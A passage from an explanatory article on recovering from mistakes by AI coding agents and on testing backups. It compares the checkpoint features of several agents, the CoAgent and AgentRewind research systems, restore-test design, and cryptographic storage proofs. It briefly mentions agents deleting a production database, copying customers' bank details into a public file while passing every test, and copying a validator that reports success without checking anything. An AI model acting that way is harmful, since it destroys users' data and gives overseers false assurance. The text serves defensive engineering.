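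Engineers who design crash recovery for networked computers have long known part of this difficulty as the output-commit problem. Suppose the small company's payment program saves its state at 5:00, instructs the bank to pay a supplier at 5:10, and crashes at 5:15. If it restarts from the 5:00 state, it has no record of the instruction and may send it again, even though the bank already has the first one. The classical solution is to hold each outgoing message until the system has stored enough to rebuild the program's state at the time of sending. After a crash, the program can then recover to 5:10 or later, so its state is consistent with the messages the bank has received.

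This works for crashes because nobody wants to return to a time before the message was sent, as they would after a mistake. If an agent told the bank to pay the wrong supplier, restoring the exact state in which it did so doesn't help. The company could have held the instruction until a person had checked it, but once the instruction is sent, the company can only compensate for the mistake, for instance by asking for the money back.

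### Checkpoints in three coding agents

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user enters a prompt, according to Anthropic. The user can later restore the conversation, the files or both. The program keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them all about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot. A user who tries to go back after that may get the message "No files were restored".

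Claude Code tracks only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. A request to one of these tools names the file, so the program can copy it first. A shell command can start any program, which may change files not named in the command. If the agent deletes a folder of invoices with a shell command, rewinding normally won't bring the folder back. But Anthropic says that in the version for developers who build their own agents, a rewind can reverse a shell command's changes to a file that an editing tool had also modified in the main conversation.

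Checkpoints also omit most edits by subagents, helpers to which the main agent hands parts of a task. A user who relies heavily on subagents could have dozens of checkpoints that contain almost none of the work.

Saving once per prompt also makes undo coarse. An agent that works for eight hours on a single prompt leaves one checkpoint, from before it started. If it made a mistake in the seventh hour, the user can either discard all the tracked edits from those eight hours or repair the damage some other way.

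GitHub's Copilot CLI, which also runs in a terminal, has changed what its undo covers. The earlier version that GitHub describes took a snapshot of the whole workspace before each prompt. Rewinding to a snapshot reversed changes made by shell commands, but it also reversed the user's own edits and deleted any file created since. The feature worked only in a Git repository, and GitHub warned that a rewind could not be undone.

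The newer version restores only files that Copilot changed, and it skips a file if someone has edited it since. This protects later work, but users who relied on the old behavior may no longer be able to undo a shell command's changes. GitHub's current page contradicts itself on this point, because the old warning that a rewind reverts the entire workspace still appears a few paragraphs below a description that says otherwise.

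Both versions skip files over 10 megabytes, and neither can restore any files from a turn that changed more than 500. If an agent wrongly rewrote 600 small files in one turn, it could not restore any of them. A large mistake can also become impossible to undo when snapshots run out of reserved space.

Google's Gemini CLI has the most complete checkpoints of the three but leaves them off by default. Once the user turns them on, the program saves all project files just before it runs a file-editing tool that the user has approved, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. It stores them in a separate "shadow" Git repository in the user's home folder and saves the conversation and the request it was about to carry out in another file. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the files, the conversation and the request, so the program proposes the same edit again. Gemini CLI also has a rewind command,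 which reverses only changes made with the agent's editing tools, not manual edits or changes made through the shell tool, according to Google's *Rewind*.

| Program | When it saves | What it can miss | When saves disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | Shell commands, most subagents' edits, linked files | After 100 newer checkpoints, or about 30 days after the session's last save |
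| Copilot CLI | During each prompt's work | Files over 10 MB, turns with over 500 changed files | When the user rewinds past them; no other limit documented |
| Gemini CLI, if turned on | Before each approved file edit | Anything outside the project | No limit documented |

Other programs leave out different changes. Kiro doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Docker's *Snapshots* says that its agent leaves out newly added files larger than 2 mebibytes. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, can save a checkpoint before a shell command runs. Its list of checkpoints includes one saved just before a terminal command that rewrote a configuration file. To do this, a program has to either recognise dangerous commands or save before every command.

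All these features save only files, so a developer who sets an approval rule should not assume that an agent's database commands can be undone just because checkpoints are on.

### CoAgent's prepare, execute and reverse steps

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can undo changes to live databases and servers when several agents work on them at once. The system assigns the agents an order at the start and lets them all act immediately. If a change arrives out of order, the system may reverse later-ranked changes, apply the late one and then reapply the others, so that the result matches what the agents would have produced if they had worked one after another.

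Every reversible tool that changes something has three parts. For a command that deletes a database, they work as follows:

1. *Prepare* runs just before the command and writes a dump of the database's structure and rows to a temporary folder.
2. *Execute* deletes the database.
3. *Reverse* is a script that rebuilds the database from the dump.

The preparation has to come first because the deletion destroys the information that the reverse script needs.

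CoAgent clears the temporary folder when the agent's session commits, which makes its results final. This is a deliberate choice that suits CoAgent's purpose, because after the commit no other agent's change can require a reversal. But the recovery window can be very short. In one test, two agents finished their work in 32.8 seconds. If the small company's agent deleted a database at 5:15 on Tuesday and its session committed at 5:20, the dump would be gone long before the bookkeeper noticed anything on Wednesday.

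Lyu and colleagues handle emails and payments much as the classical solution handles output. They mark the tools that send emails or make payments as unrecoverable, and the software doesn't run them until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This prevents an agent from sending an email based on information that another agent is about to change, but not from sending one that is wrong for other reasons.

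Lyu and colleagues report that, on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, their system came within 5 percent of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. In a longer test on a server cluster, a separate agent wrote tools as other agents requested them. It wrote 12 tools that change something, each with a reverse script that could run. The guarantee assumes that every change goes through a registered tool. The software does not detect edits that an employee makes directly to the database, so a reversal could overwrite them.

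### AgentRewind's joint restoration

A checkpoint can also let an agent abandon a failed approach. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the working folder together each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can list earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note. It takes the results of steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so emails sent in those steps do not go out twice. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint and the new attempt repeats that step, the email might be sent again.

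In one case, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue its files without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six with valid images. An agent that couldn't rewind tried to recreate the damaged files, but the copies didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs and finished the task.

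Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 long engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. The table shows the share that GPT-5.4 completed.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
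| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files produced worse results than never rewinding. The agent then works from a conversation that describes the old files, while the changes from its abandoned attempt are still on the disk. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Gemini CLI all let users rewind only the conversation, which is useful when the files are fine and the discussion has gone wrong, but could make things worse after a damaging edit.

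The researchers also restarted 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, each from its failed state. Agents that could rewind completed 15, compared with four for agents that could only continue. The gains may be smaller on other work, because the 82 tasks deliberately contain steps that can spoil one another, which gives rewinding more to repair. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the success rate rose from 78.7 to 83.1 percent.

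A rewind restores only files inside the working folder, and not all of those. Zhuang and colleagues leave files that hold passwords and other secrets out of the snapshots, so if an agent overwrites one, a rewind doesn't restore it. When the working folder is a Git repository, a rewind restores the project's files but not Git's own records, so any history the agent rewrote stays rewritten.

### Rollback in research on long-running agents

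When an agent keeps information between sessions, there is more to undo than changes to one conversation and one folder. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works for their survey of such agents and found that research focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how to govern or recover it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They present the collection as a map of the field rather than a full census, so it can't show how many products lack rollback.

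The survey distinguishes an agent's memories from workflow records, such as a list of open tasks, and from commitments in the outside world. Each needs a different repair. Suppose an agent wrongly remembers that a customer is entitled to refunds. Someone has to correct that memory and anything the agent derived from it, and reopen the refund request that the task list shows as approved. If the refund has already been paid, neither correction recovers the money.

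Ding and colleagues add that outside commitments should remain traceable to the internal records that led to them. A careless rollback can break this link. If someone restored the agent's memory to last week's state without keeping a copy of the newer one, the refund would still be on the bank statement, but there would be no record of why the agent paid it.

### Checkpoints for the person overseeing the agent

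Most of these checkpoints serve someone who wants to finish a task and notices errors quickly. In the AgentRewind experiments, a program checked each submission and told the agent which requirement it had failed. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews the agent's progress, either on a schedule or when the agent asks, and decides whether to go back. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. But neither method involves a human overseer in the decision, and some mistakes don't prevent the agent from completing the task. An agent that copies customers' bank details into a public file may pass every test and have no reason to rewind.

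An overseer who discovers that file a week later may find the checkpoints gone. A developer who sends Claude Code 25 prompts a day in one long session replaces all 100 checkpoints in four days, before the 30-day limit. Checkpoints stored on the agent's machine can also disappear in the same ways as its local transcripts. Even if they survive on a developer's laptop, the overseer may have no access to them.

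Older checkpoints are also harder to use. After a week, colleagues have probably edited some of the same files. Copilot CLI would skip those files and leave the agent's mistake in them, while Kiro would restore them and lose the colleagues' edits.

Rewinding can also remove evidence. When a user goes back in Copilot CLI, the program removes all later messages and tool calls from the session, so an overseer who opens that session later won't find the command that caused the trouble. AgentRewind has a better design for oversight. It starts a new log file after each rewind and records which earlier run it came from, so an investigator can still read the abandoned attempt, provided someone keeps the logs.

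Task checkpoints could still be a good basis for longer protection, because the software makes them just before each change. CoAgent could move its dumps to separate storage at the commit instead of deleting them. If the small company's database produced 5-gigabyte dumps and its agents made 20 risky changes a day, keeping the dumps for 60 days would take 6 terabytes, or about $138 a month at the storage price used earlier. The reverse scripts would no longer be safe to run automatically, since they work correctly only after the software has undone every later change. An administrator would have to load the dump onto a spare machine and extract what was lost. The company would also be storing 1,200 extra copies of its customers' payment records, so it might prefer to save only the rows that each change affects.

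## Testing restores continuously

Keeping an agent's database dumps for 60 days is useful only if someone can still load them on day 59. The surest way to check this is a restore test, which rebuilds data from a copy and verifies the result before anyone needs it. In 2017, a single restore test would have shown GitLab's engineers that their nightly backup job was producing no usable dumps.

### The steps of a restore test

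At the small company, a test program might start every morning at 5:00, three hours after the backup job:

1. **Choose a copy.** The program takes the newest backup and, on some days, an older one too.
2. **Rebuild it in isolation.** It loads the backup onto a spare machine that cannot reach the live database, the mail server or the bank.
3. **Check the content.** It runs queries with predictable answers, such as whether every payment belongs to an order.
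4. **Measure age and duration.** It notes the date of the newest payment and how long the restore took.
5. **Record the result.** It saves the name of the copy, the measurements and the outcome outside the live system.
6. **Report success.** If every check passes, it sends a message to a separate system, which alerts someone when no message arrives in time.

The spare machine needs to be isolated because software using the restored database can affect live systems and customers. If the website's software started there with access to the mail server, it might send customers a second set of payment reminders.

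Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a test by the integrity of the data, the recovery time and the amount of recent data lost. The last two can reveal faults that content checks miss. If the newest payment in Wednesday's backup dates from Monday, there may have been no payments on Tuesday, or the backup job may be copying a replica that has stopped receiving changes. A restore that took two hours in January and five in June will probably soon miss a six-hour target.

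### Alarms on missing success

This alarm goes off when a success message doesn't arrive, so a lost failure email like GitLab's cannot silence it. It also goes off if the machine is switched off or someone has deleted the schedule, cases in which no program is running to report a failure. GitLab's broken dump job would have set it off within a day or two.

GitLab now uses this method. According to GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*, each successful restore test sends a check-in to an outside service, Dead Man's Snitch, which pages staff after a set number of missed check-ins.

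Someone has to decide how long to wait for a successful test before sending an alert. Robust Perception's *Idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs* gives the example of a daily job that triggers an alert after 26 hours without a success. Prometheus is a widely used monitoring program, and its guide *Alerting* suggests allowing time for at least two full runs, because a single failure should not need a person's attention. A job that runs every four hours and takes one hour would get ten hours. By the same rule, a daily test that takes two hours would get 52 hours.

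The longer deadline avoids many false alarms. At GitLab, tests quite often fail because the test project has reached its limit on processors or network addresses, which is unrelated to whether the backup works. But with the shorter deadline, a real fault is detected a day sooner.

The alarm itself can break, for example if it calls the phone of someone who has left the company. Prometheus recommends testing the whole path an alert takes, including the email a person receives. The small company could hold back one success message every few months and see whether anyone gets a call.

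### How often to test

Suppose the restore path breaks at random at an average rate λ, and stays broken until the next test, when someone repairs it at once. The chance that it is still working at time *t* after a test is e^(−λ*t*), so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the interval *T* between tests gives the share of time for which the path is broken without anyone knowing:

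(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

When breaks are rare compared with tests, this is roughly λ*T*/2, because a break lasts about half an interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, apply the same calculation to industrial safety equipment, such as a valve that must close before a tank overfills. Such a valve can be stuck for months without anyone noticing, because it is rarely needed.

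The table assumes one break every two years.

| Time between tests | Share of time broken unnoticed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 78 days |
| Three months | 6% | 22 days |
| One month | 2% | 7.5 days |
| One day | 0.07% | 6 hours |

*Test Data Recovery*, in the Controls Assessment Specification, a guide to checking companies' security measures, calls for testing a sample of systems at least every three months. If a company tests a different quarter of its systems every three months, it tests each one only once a year, and the figure for each system rises from 6 percent to 21 percent.

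The interval between tests should also be well below the retention period. Suppose the small company tests once a month and its backup job breaks the day after a test. The last good copy expires two weeks later, about two weeks before the company learns of the fault. With weekly tests, the company would have found the fault while it still had about a week of good copies.

A backup is also unusable while people repair it, and Lundteigen and Rausand count this time separately from the time before anyone knows of the fault. If a backup breaks once every two years and each repair takes two days, it is under repair about 0.27 percent of the time. That is four times as long as it stays broken unnoticed with daily tests. A company that already tests daily would therefore gain more from faster repairs than from hourly tests. A known fault is also less dangerous than an unnoticed one, because people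 can postpone risky work until the backup is usable again.

The formula assumes that breaks are equally likely at any time, but they probably cluster around upgrades, password changes and moves to new machines. GitLab tells its engineers to check that the restore tests still pass a day or two after they upgrade or reconfigure the backup tool.

### Google's tests and the 2011 Gmail restore

Google recommends automating restore tests and running them continuously, because people find manual tests tedious and do them too rarely. Through its tests, Google has found empty backups, too few machines for a restore, and restores that took too long or depended on something outside the team's control, such as a tape vault that was not open around the clock.

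Google tests only a sample of its backups. High Scalability's *How Google Backs Up the Internet Along With Exabytes of Other Data* summarises a talk by Raymond Blum, who led a team responsible for keeping Google's data safe. The team constantly picked 5 percent of backups at random and restored them. The original data had usually changed by then, so the team compared checksums, which are short codes calculated from the contents. Sampling finds widespread faults more reliably than isolated ones. If a fault affects 100 of 1,000 backups, a sample of 50 has less than a 1 percent chance of missing it. If only one backup is bad, the sample has a 95 percent chance of missing it.

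Google also expects some restores to fail on the first attempt. Blum, in *Solidifying The Cloud*, recommends alerts for unexpected types or rates of failure. This suits a company that restores thousands of backups, but the small company has one database and should look into every failure.

Google needed its tape backups on February 27, 2011, when some Gmail users found their accounts empty. *Gmail back soon for everyone* (Treynor, 2011) reports that a bug in a storage software update affected 0.02 percent of users and deleted several copies of their mail. The tapes were offline, so the bug could not affect them. Google had never used this tape system for a large restore of live Gmail data, but its staff had simulated similar losses many times.

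Google restored all the accounts within several hours of its initial estimate, and it credits these rehearsals for that accuracy. But on February 28 Treynor wrote that the work might take longer than originally expected, so Google may have revised its first estimate.

Accounts of how long the restore took also differ. Blum says restoring the data took less than two days, while Google describes a four-day incident. Both can be right, because Google had copied the remaining users' data off the tapes by midday on March 1, but most of those users did not have working mailboxes until late on March 2. A restore test that stopped timing once the files were on disk would have missed the delay before the mailboxes worked.

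The tapes also couldn't restore mail that had never arrived. Gmail probably failed to deliver messages sent to the affected users during a 20-hour period, though the senders would have received a notice.

Rehearsals also helped with the Google Music recovery in 2012. In earlier exercises, technicians had found that for very large restores, loading tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster than using the tape libraries' robots. But the exercises had not prepared Google for the tapes that its vendor left out.

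### Google's checks on live data

Alongside restore tests, Google runs programs called validators that check Gmail's live data and show when a restore is necessary. The largest is too big to run in full every day, so Google divides its work into 10 to 14 parts and checks one part a day. An error could go unnoticed for up to two weeks. Google Drive's validators check that the contents of files match the folder listings. In 2013 they automatically repaired a fault that might otherwise have become an emergency.

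Google advises engineers to write validators that check only rules whose violation would be disastrous for users. If a validator also fails after harmless changes, engineers stop using it.

The small company could run the same queries on its live database and on each restored copy. If the live data fails a check that last week's copy passes, the damage is recent and the backup can probably repair it. If both fail, someone has to check older copies, and should first place a hold on the oldest ones.

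### How GitLab and DataTalks.Club test restores

GitLab and DataTalks.Club both added automated restore tests after losing a database. In 2020 GitLab tested restores of its main database twice a day. The late-morning test ran shortly after the daily full backup finished, so it checked the new backup and a little of the log. The other test ran just after midnight, when the next backup had only just begun, so it had to start from the previous backup and replay much more of the log, which would reveal any gap in that part of the log.

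GitLab's current policy requires restoring the database to a chosen point in time every day and running queries on the result. Every hour, GitLab also restores a randomly chosen disk snapshot of Git repositories and checks it for recent commits. GitLab exempts the storage service that holds large files, reasoning that versioning and soft deletion already protect them. Recovering those files therefore depends on retention settings and permissions that no restore test checks.

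Alexey Grigorev admits that DataTalks.Club had not fully tested restoring from backups before an agent deleted the course platform's database. A program now creates a new database from the automated backup at about 3 a.m. every night, an hour after AWS makes the backup. The restore takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then runs a query that counts the rows in the table of email addresses. If the query works, the workflow stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays only for storage, and then deletes the previous night's copy.

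The rebuilt database also serves as a spare that Grigorev can start if the live one fails. Unlike an ordinary replica, it doesn't receive later changes, so it wouldn't repeat a mistaken deletion. This protection lasts only until the next rebuild. If the small company used this method, the employee's mistake at 5:15 on Tuesday afternoon would be in the copy made at 3:00 on Wednesday morning. The workflow would then delete the last rebuilt copy that contained the payments table, more than eight hours before the bookkeeper noticed.

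The workflow also needs permission to delete a database every night. A bug could make it delete the live database instead, so Grigorev's deletion protection matters here too.

### Scheduled restore tests in AWS Backup

A company can also pay a cloud provider to run most of this procedure. AWS (2023) added scheduled restore tests to AWS Backup, its central backup service, in November 2023. According to AWS's *Restore testing*, the customer sets how often tests run, how old a copy may be (up to 365 days), and whether AWS tests the latest copy or a random one. AWS then restores one copy of each database or disk in the plan and measures how long this takes. It deletes the restored version either immediately or after up to 168 hours, to give the customer time to check it.

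By default, a restore test passes if AWS finishes the restore, and customers have to write their own checks of the restored data. AWS's *Restore testing validation* includes a sample program that marks every restore as successful, with a note to add a real check. A hurried developer or a coding agent could easily copy the sample without adding one. The company would then have a long record of successful validations, even though its restored data had never been checked.

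Missing backups are a more serious problem. If a database has no copy in the chosen age range, AWS leaves it out of the test. Suppose the small company's plan accepts copies from the past seven days and its backup job stopped ten days ago. The database is no longer tested, so an alarm for failed tests wouldn't go off. An alarm for missing success messages would, provided it was set to check for one from each database by name.

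The documentation also lists common reasons for failed tests, such as a restore role (the set of permissions the test uses) that cannot read the encryption key. This failure might be a fault in the test alone, and a passing test does not prove that an administrator restoring the database in an emergency can read the key.

### Faults that frequent tests do not find

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, extend the formula to tests that miss some faults. They call the share of faults that a test can reveal its coverage, here written *c*. The other faults stay hidden until a real emergency or a complete overhaul. If a company carries out a full recovery rehearsal every *L* years, and the rehearsal finds everything, then

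share of time broken unnoticed ≈ *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2.

The second term does not depend on *T*, so more frequent tests cannot reduce it. Suppose tests reveal nine faults in ten, rehearsals take place every two years, and the path still breaks once every two years. The path is then broken without anyone knowing about 6.9 percent of the time with monthly tests and 5.1 percent with daily tests, and testing even more often cannot bring the figure below 5 percent. If better checks revealed 98 percent of faults, daily tests would reduce it to about 1.1 percent.

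Weak content checks are one reason for low coverage. When the small company's agent wrongly marked 60 payments as refunded, the number of rows stayed the same, so a check that only counted rows would have passed. Google recommends verifying data once it has stopped changing. The company could record November's payment total in December and compare it with the total in every later restored copy. The total would change if a November payment were wrongly marked as refunded or legitimately refunded late, so someone would have to check the cause of any difference.

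Tests of the newest copy also reveal little about older ones, which may lack a column that the current website needs or depend on a key that someone has since destroyed. The company could therefore restore a random older copy each night as well. If it kept 60 nightly copies, about 36 percent would still expire untested. But if a change had made every copy more than 30 days old unusable, half of the random choices would fail, and the company would find the problem in two nights on average. Running the current website on the restored copy would reveal more problems than running queries alone, which is why Google Cloud recommends testing the whole application.

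An isolated test also leaves out much of a real recovery. It runs at a quiet hour, with its own permissions, and it never loads anything back into the live database. In an emergency, several people may need machines at once, and other backups may be using the same disks or tape drives. Rehearsals cover more of these conditions. GitLab holds one every quarter and measures the recovery time and the data lost.

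### Costs and extra copies

Testing every copy takes longer as the data grows. In 2021 GitLab's main database took up about 14 tebibytes, and its tool could restore between 1.5 and 2 tebibytes an hour, so fetching one full backup would take seven to nine hours, not counting the time to replay logs. Google estimates that a single program would need 80 years to read 700 petabytes once. Very large services therefore split the work among many machines and also check samples of stored blocks without doing a full restore.

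The small company's costs are much lower. If each test takes two hours on a machine that rents for 50 cents an hour, daily tests cost $365 a year. That is little to pay for protection against permanent data loss, which we estimated earlier would waste a thousand hours of work.

Each test also creates another complete copy of the customers' payment records. People often guard test machines less carefully than live ones, so the company should restrict access to the spare machine and delete the data when the test ends. AWS notes that deleting files restored to its S3 storage service may take several days. If the restored version includes customer records the company has since erased, the test briefly brings them back.

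### Planted test records

Many repairs put a few lost records back into a live database, which a full restore test doesn't cover. A company can practise this kind of repair by creating test records in the live database, deleting them and then recovering them. Prometheus's advice to send a test alert through the whole alerting chain follows the same principle.

The small company could do this as follows:

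1. At noon on Monday, a program adds a fictional customer with one payment and saves the details elsewhere.
2. At 2:00 on Tuesday morning, the nightly job backs up the record.
3. At noon on Tuesday, the program deletes the record in the same way an employee or agent would.
4. Thirteen days later, at noon on a Monday, the program finds the right backup, extracts the record, loads it into the live database and compares it with the saved details.

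Only Tuesday's backup contains the record, and it expires fourteen hours after the recovery, so the exercise tests the end of the recovery window. If someone had shortened the retention period to seven nights, daily restores of the newest backup would keep passing, but this recovery would fail. The company could repeat this test daily by planting a new record each day. It could also try to recover a record after fifteen days, which should fail. If that succeeded, the company would be keeping customers' data longer than its own rules allow.

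Planted records carry some risk. The program needs permission to change the live database, so a bug in it could damage real payments. The company must also leave the fictional records out of its accounts, or they will end up in its tax return. Recovering one simple record doesn't show how long it would take to recover a million, or whether the company could restore a payment linked to orders, refunds and invoices that have changed since.

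## Checking stored copies without a full restore

If the small company restores one random older copy each night, about a third of its 60 copies will still expire untested. Checking only that the stored bytes are still there and have not changed takes less work than a restore, so the company can do it for every copy.

### Checksums and scrubbing

A storage system can calculate a checksum when it writes a block of data and check the block against it whenever someone reads the block. People rarely read backups, so damage to one can go unnoticed for months. Many systems therefore scrub their disks, which means regularly rereading every block. If a block is damaged, the system rebuilds it from redundant data on other disks.

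The best-known measurements come from *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2007), which examined 1.53 million hard disks for latent sector errors, spots that a disk can no longer read. NetApp, a maker of storage systems, shipped the disks from 2004 onwards. *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, by Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, later reanalysed part of the data. It reports that 3.45 percent of the disks in the original study developed such errors, and that scrubbing found more than 60 percent of the errors before any application ran into them.

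A disk can also return wrong data without reporting an error. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, reports about 400,000 failed checksums over 41 months, all on 3,855 disks. In an average year, failed checksums affected 0.47 percent of the cheaper disks and 0.04 percent of the more expensive ones, while latent sector errors affected 9.5 and 1.4 percent. Systems found about 8 percent of the failed checksums only while rebuilding a failed disk, when the redundant data needed for a repair may already be gone.

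Flash drives have since replaced many hard disks. *Flash Reliability in Production* (Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant, 2016) studied ten models in Google's data centers. Among the eight older models, between 19 and 63 percent of drives had a read error in their first four years that persisted after retries. Flash drives needed replacing less often than hard disks but had more uncorrectable errors. These rates are too old to predict how a new drive will behave, but uncorrectable errors are still a problem. *Be SMART, Save I/O* (Arifuzzaman, Bhuiyan and colleagues) says that larger storage systems and heavier use have cut the average time between them from months to hours.

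Scrubbing every one or two weeks is common. More frequent scrubbing finds damage sooner but slows the disk's other work. Fixed intervals work better than random ones because damage is more likely to begin during a long gap than a short one. According to *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024), a tutorial on groups of disks that share redundant data, random intervals double the probability of a bad sector compared with fixed ones. The order of reading also matters because errors tend to cluster. Schroeder and colleagues found that sampling a little of each region in turn, instead of reading the disk from end to end, cut the average detection time by 10 to 20 percent at the usual intervals.

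Checksums can miss a write that never reached the disk. One disk model in the NetApp data sometimes reported that it had saved data when it had not, and lost the data if the power was then cut. The old block then remains on the disk with its old checksum, and the two match. If the small company also records each backup's checksum on another system, an old file left in place of a new one won't match the recorded checksum.

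Scrubbing also doesn't detect mistaken changes. If an agent overwrites a backup with an empty file, the storage system calculates a new checksum for the empty file, and every later scrub passes.

### Proof from a remote storage service

A company that rents storage from a service cannot scrub the disks itself. It could ask the service for a backup's checksum, but the service might have calculated the checksum when the file arrived and saved it in a catalogue. In that case, the service could return the right checksum long after losing the file.

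*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a simple remedy. Before uploading a file, the owner calculates several hashes of it, mixing a different secret key into each, and keeps the keys and hashes. For each check, the owner reveals one key and asks for the matching hash. The service could not have calculated that hash in advance because it did not have the key. Each key works only once, and the service must read the whole file for every check. This would work for the small company's 5-gigabyte dumps but would be slow and expensive for a very large archive.

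Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, avoid reading the whole file by checking random blocks. Their main method works as follows:

1. The owner divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each one. The owner uploads the blocks and tags, keeps the keys, and can delete the original file.
2. For each check, the owner sends fresh random values that determine which blocks to use and a multiplier for each.
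3. The service treats each chosen block as a number, multiplies it by its multiplier and adds up the results. It calculates a short code from this sum and combines the blocks' tags using the same multipliers.
4. The owner uses the secret keys to check that the code and the combined tag match.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a 4-gigabyte file with a million blocks. The service stores another 128 megabytes of tags. The owner keeps about 3 kilobytes, sends 168 bytes for each check and receives 148 in return.

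The multipliers prevent the service from answering from a saved summary of the data. Suppose two blocks contain the numbers 4 and 9. If the service only had to return their sum, it could save 13 and delete both blocks. With multipliers of 3 and 5, the answer is 3 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 57, and with 2 and 7 it is 71. The service cannot work out either answer from 13. If it saved both 57 and 71, it could solve for the two blocks, so the data would still be recoverable.

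In the actual method, the tag for block *b*ᵢ is

*T*ᵢ = (*h*(*W*ᵢ) × *g*^*b*ᵢ)^*d* mod *N*,

where *W*ᵢ combines a secret with the block's position, *h* is a hash function, *g* and *N* are public numbers, and *d* is secret. The owner picks a secret number *s* for each check and sends *g*^*s*. If the multipliers are *a*ᵢ and the weighted sum of the blocks is *M*, the service returns the product of the *T*ᵢ^*a*ᵢ and a hash of (*g*^*s*)^*M*. The owner has a second secret number, *e*, that reverses the effect of *d*. After raising the product to the power *e* and dividing out the *h*(*W*ᵢ) terms, the owner is left with *g*^*M*. Raising that to the power *s* and hashing the result should give the same hash that the service sent.

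Juels and Kaliski's main method, which they call a proof of retrievability, uses hidden check blocks instead. The owner encrypts the file, adds blocks of random values called sentinels, and shuffles all the blocks into a secret order. Encrypted data also looks random, so the service cannot tell which blocks are sentinels. For each check, the owner asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. The service has to keep every block to be sure of answering correctly. The owner needs only a key and a counter to recalculate the positions and values.

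Asking for a sentinel reveals where it is, so each one works only once. In Juels and Kaliski's example, a 2-gigabyte file has a million sentinels and each check uses 1,000, so they last almost three years at one check a day. The method suits files that never change, which should be true of most backups.

A service can pass these checks and still refuse to hand over the file. It might also have moved the file to slower storage than the customer paid for. Juels and Kaliski suggest counting a block as missing if it arrives too late, which would reveal the slower storage before an emergency.

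### The chance that a sample finds a loss

Suppose a fraction *f* of a file's blocks is missing. A randomly chosen block is intact with probability 1 − *f*, so *c* random blocks are all intact with probability (1 − *f*)^*c*. The chance of catching the loss is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*.

The number of blocks to check does not depend on the file's size. If 1 percent of the blocks are missing, checking 460 at random gives a 99 percent chance of detecting the loss, whether the file is 4 gigabytes or 4 petabytes.

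| Share of blocks missing | Chance of detection, 300 blocks | Chance of detection, 460 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 37% |
| One block in a million | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The formula assumes that a damaged block always gives a wrong answer, but Juels and Kaliski allow for a service that sometimes answers correctly even for blocks it has corrupted. If half a percent of their example file is corrupted, the formula gives a 99.3 percent chance that 1,000 sentinels reveal the damage, while they guarantee only 71 percent. The chance that twelve such checks all miss the damage is less than one in a million.

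Small losses are much harder to catch, and some are disastrous. Suppose one block of a 4-gigabyte backup contains the index that shows where each table begins, and the backup is useless without it. If the service loses that block, checking 460 blocks a day has less than a 3 percent chance of detecting the loss within 60 days. The same is true of a block that holds an encryption key. The simplest precaution is to keep extra copies of such small, essential items and check them every time instead of sampling them.

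Error-correcting codes protect the rest of the file by adding redundant blocks. Juels and Kaliski's example adds 32 blocks to every 223, which makes the file about 14 percent larger. The code can repair up to 16 damaged blocks in each group of 255, or up to 32 if tags show which blocks are damaged.

But a fault that destroyed 33 neighbouring blocks could still ruin a group, and a sample of 460 blocks from the enlarged 4-gigabyte file would have only about a 1 percent chance of detecting it. Both methods therefore scatter each group across the file in a secret order. A fault then has to be large to ruin any group, and sampling easily detects large faults. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, adding such a code cuts the chance of undetected damage from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

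Shuffling the whole file would slow a restore, because disks read neighbouring blocks more than ten times faster than scattered ones. Ateniese and colleagues instead leave the original data in order and shuffle only the redundant blocks, though they still form each group from secretly chosen parts of the file.

Redundant data within a single disk can also help repair latent sector errors, but researchers disagree about how well this works. *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* favors one such code over scrubbing, arguing that it makes a disk system as reliable as one without sector errors while using about 6 percent more space. Schroeder and colleagues tested the code on the NetApp data and found it much weaker than its designers predicted, because real errors cluster more than the designers assumed. The NetApp data is the better guide, though it comes from old disks.

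### Showing that a log has not changed

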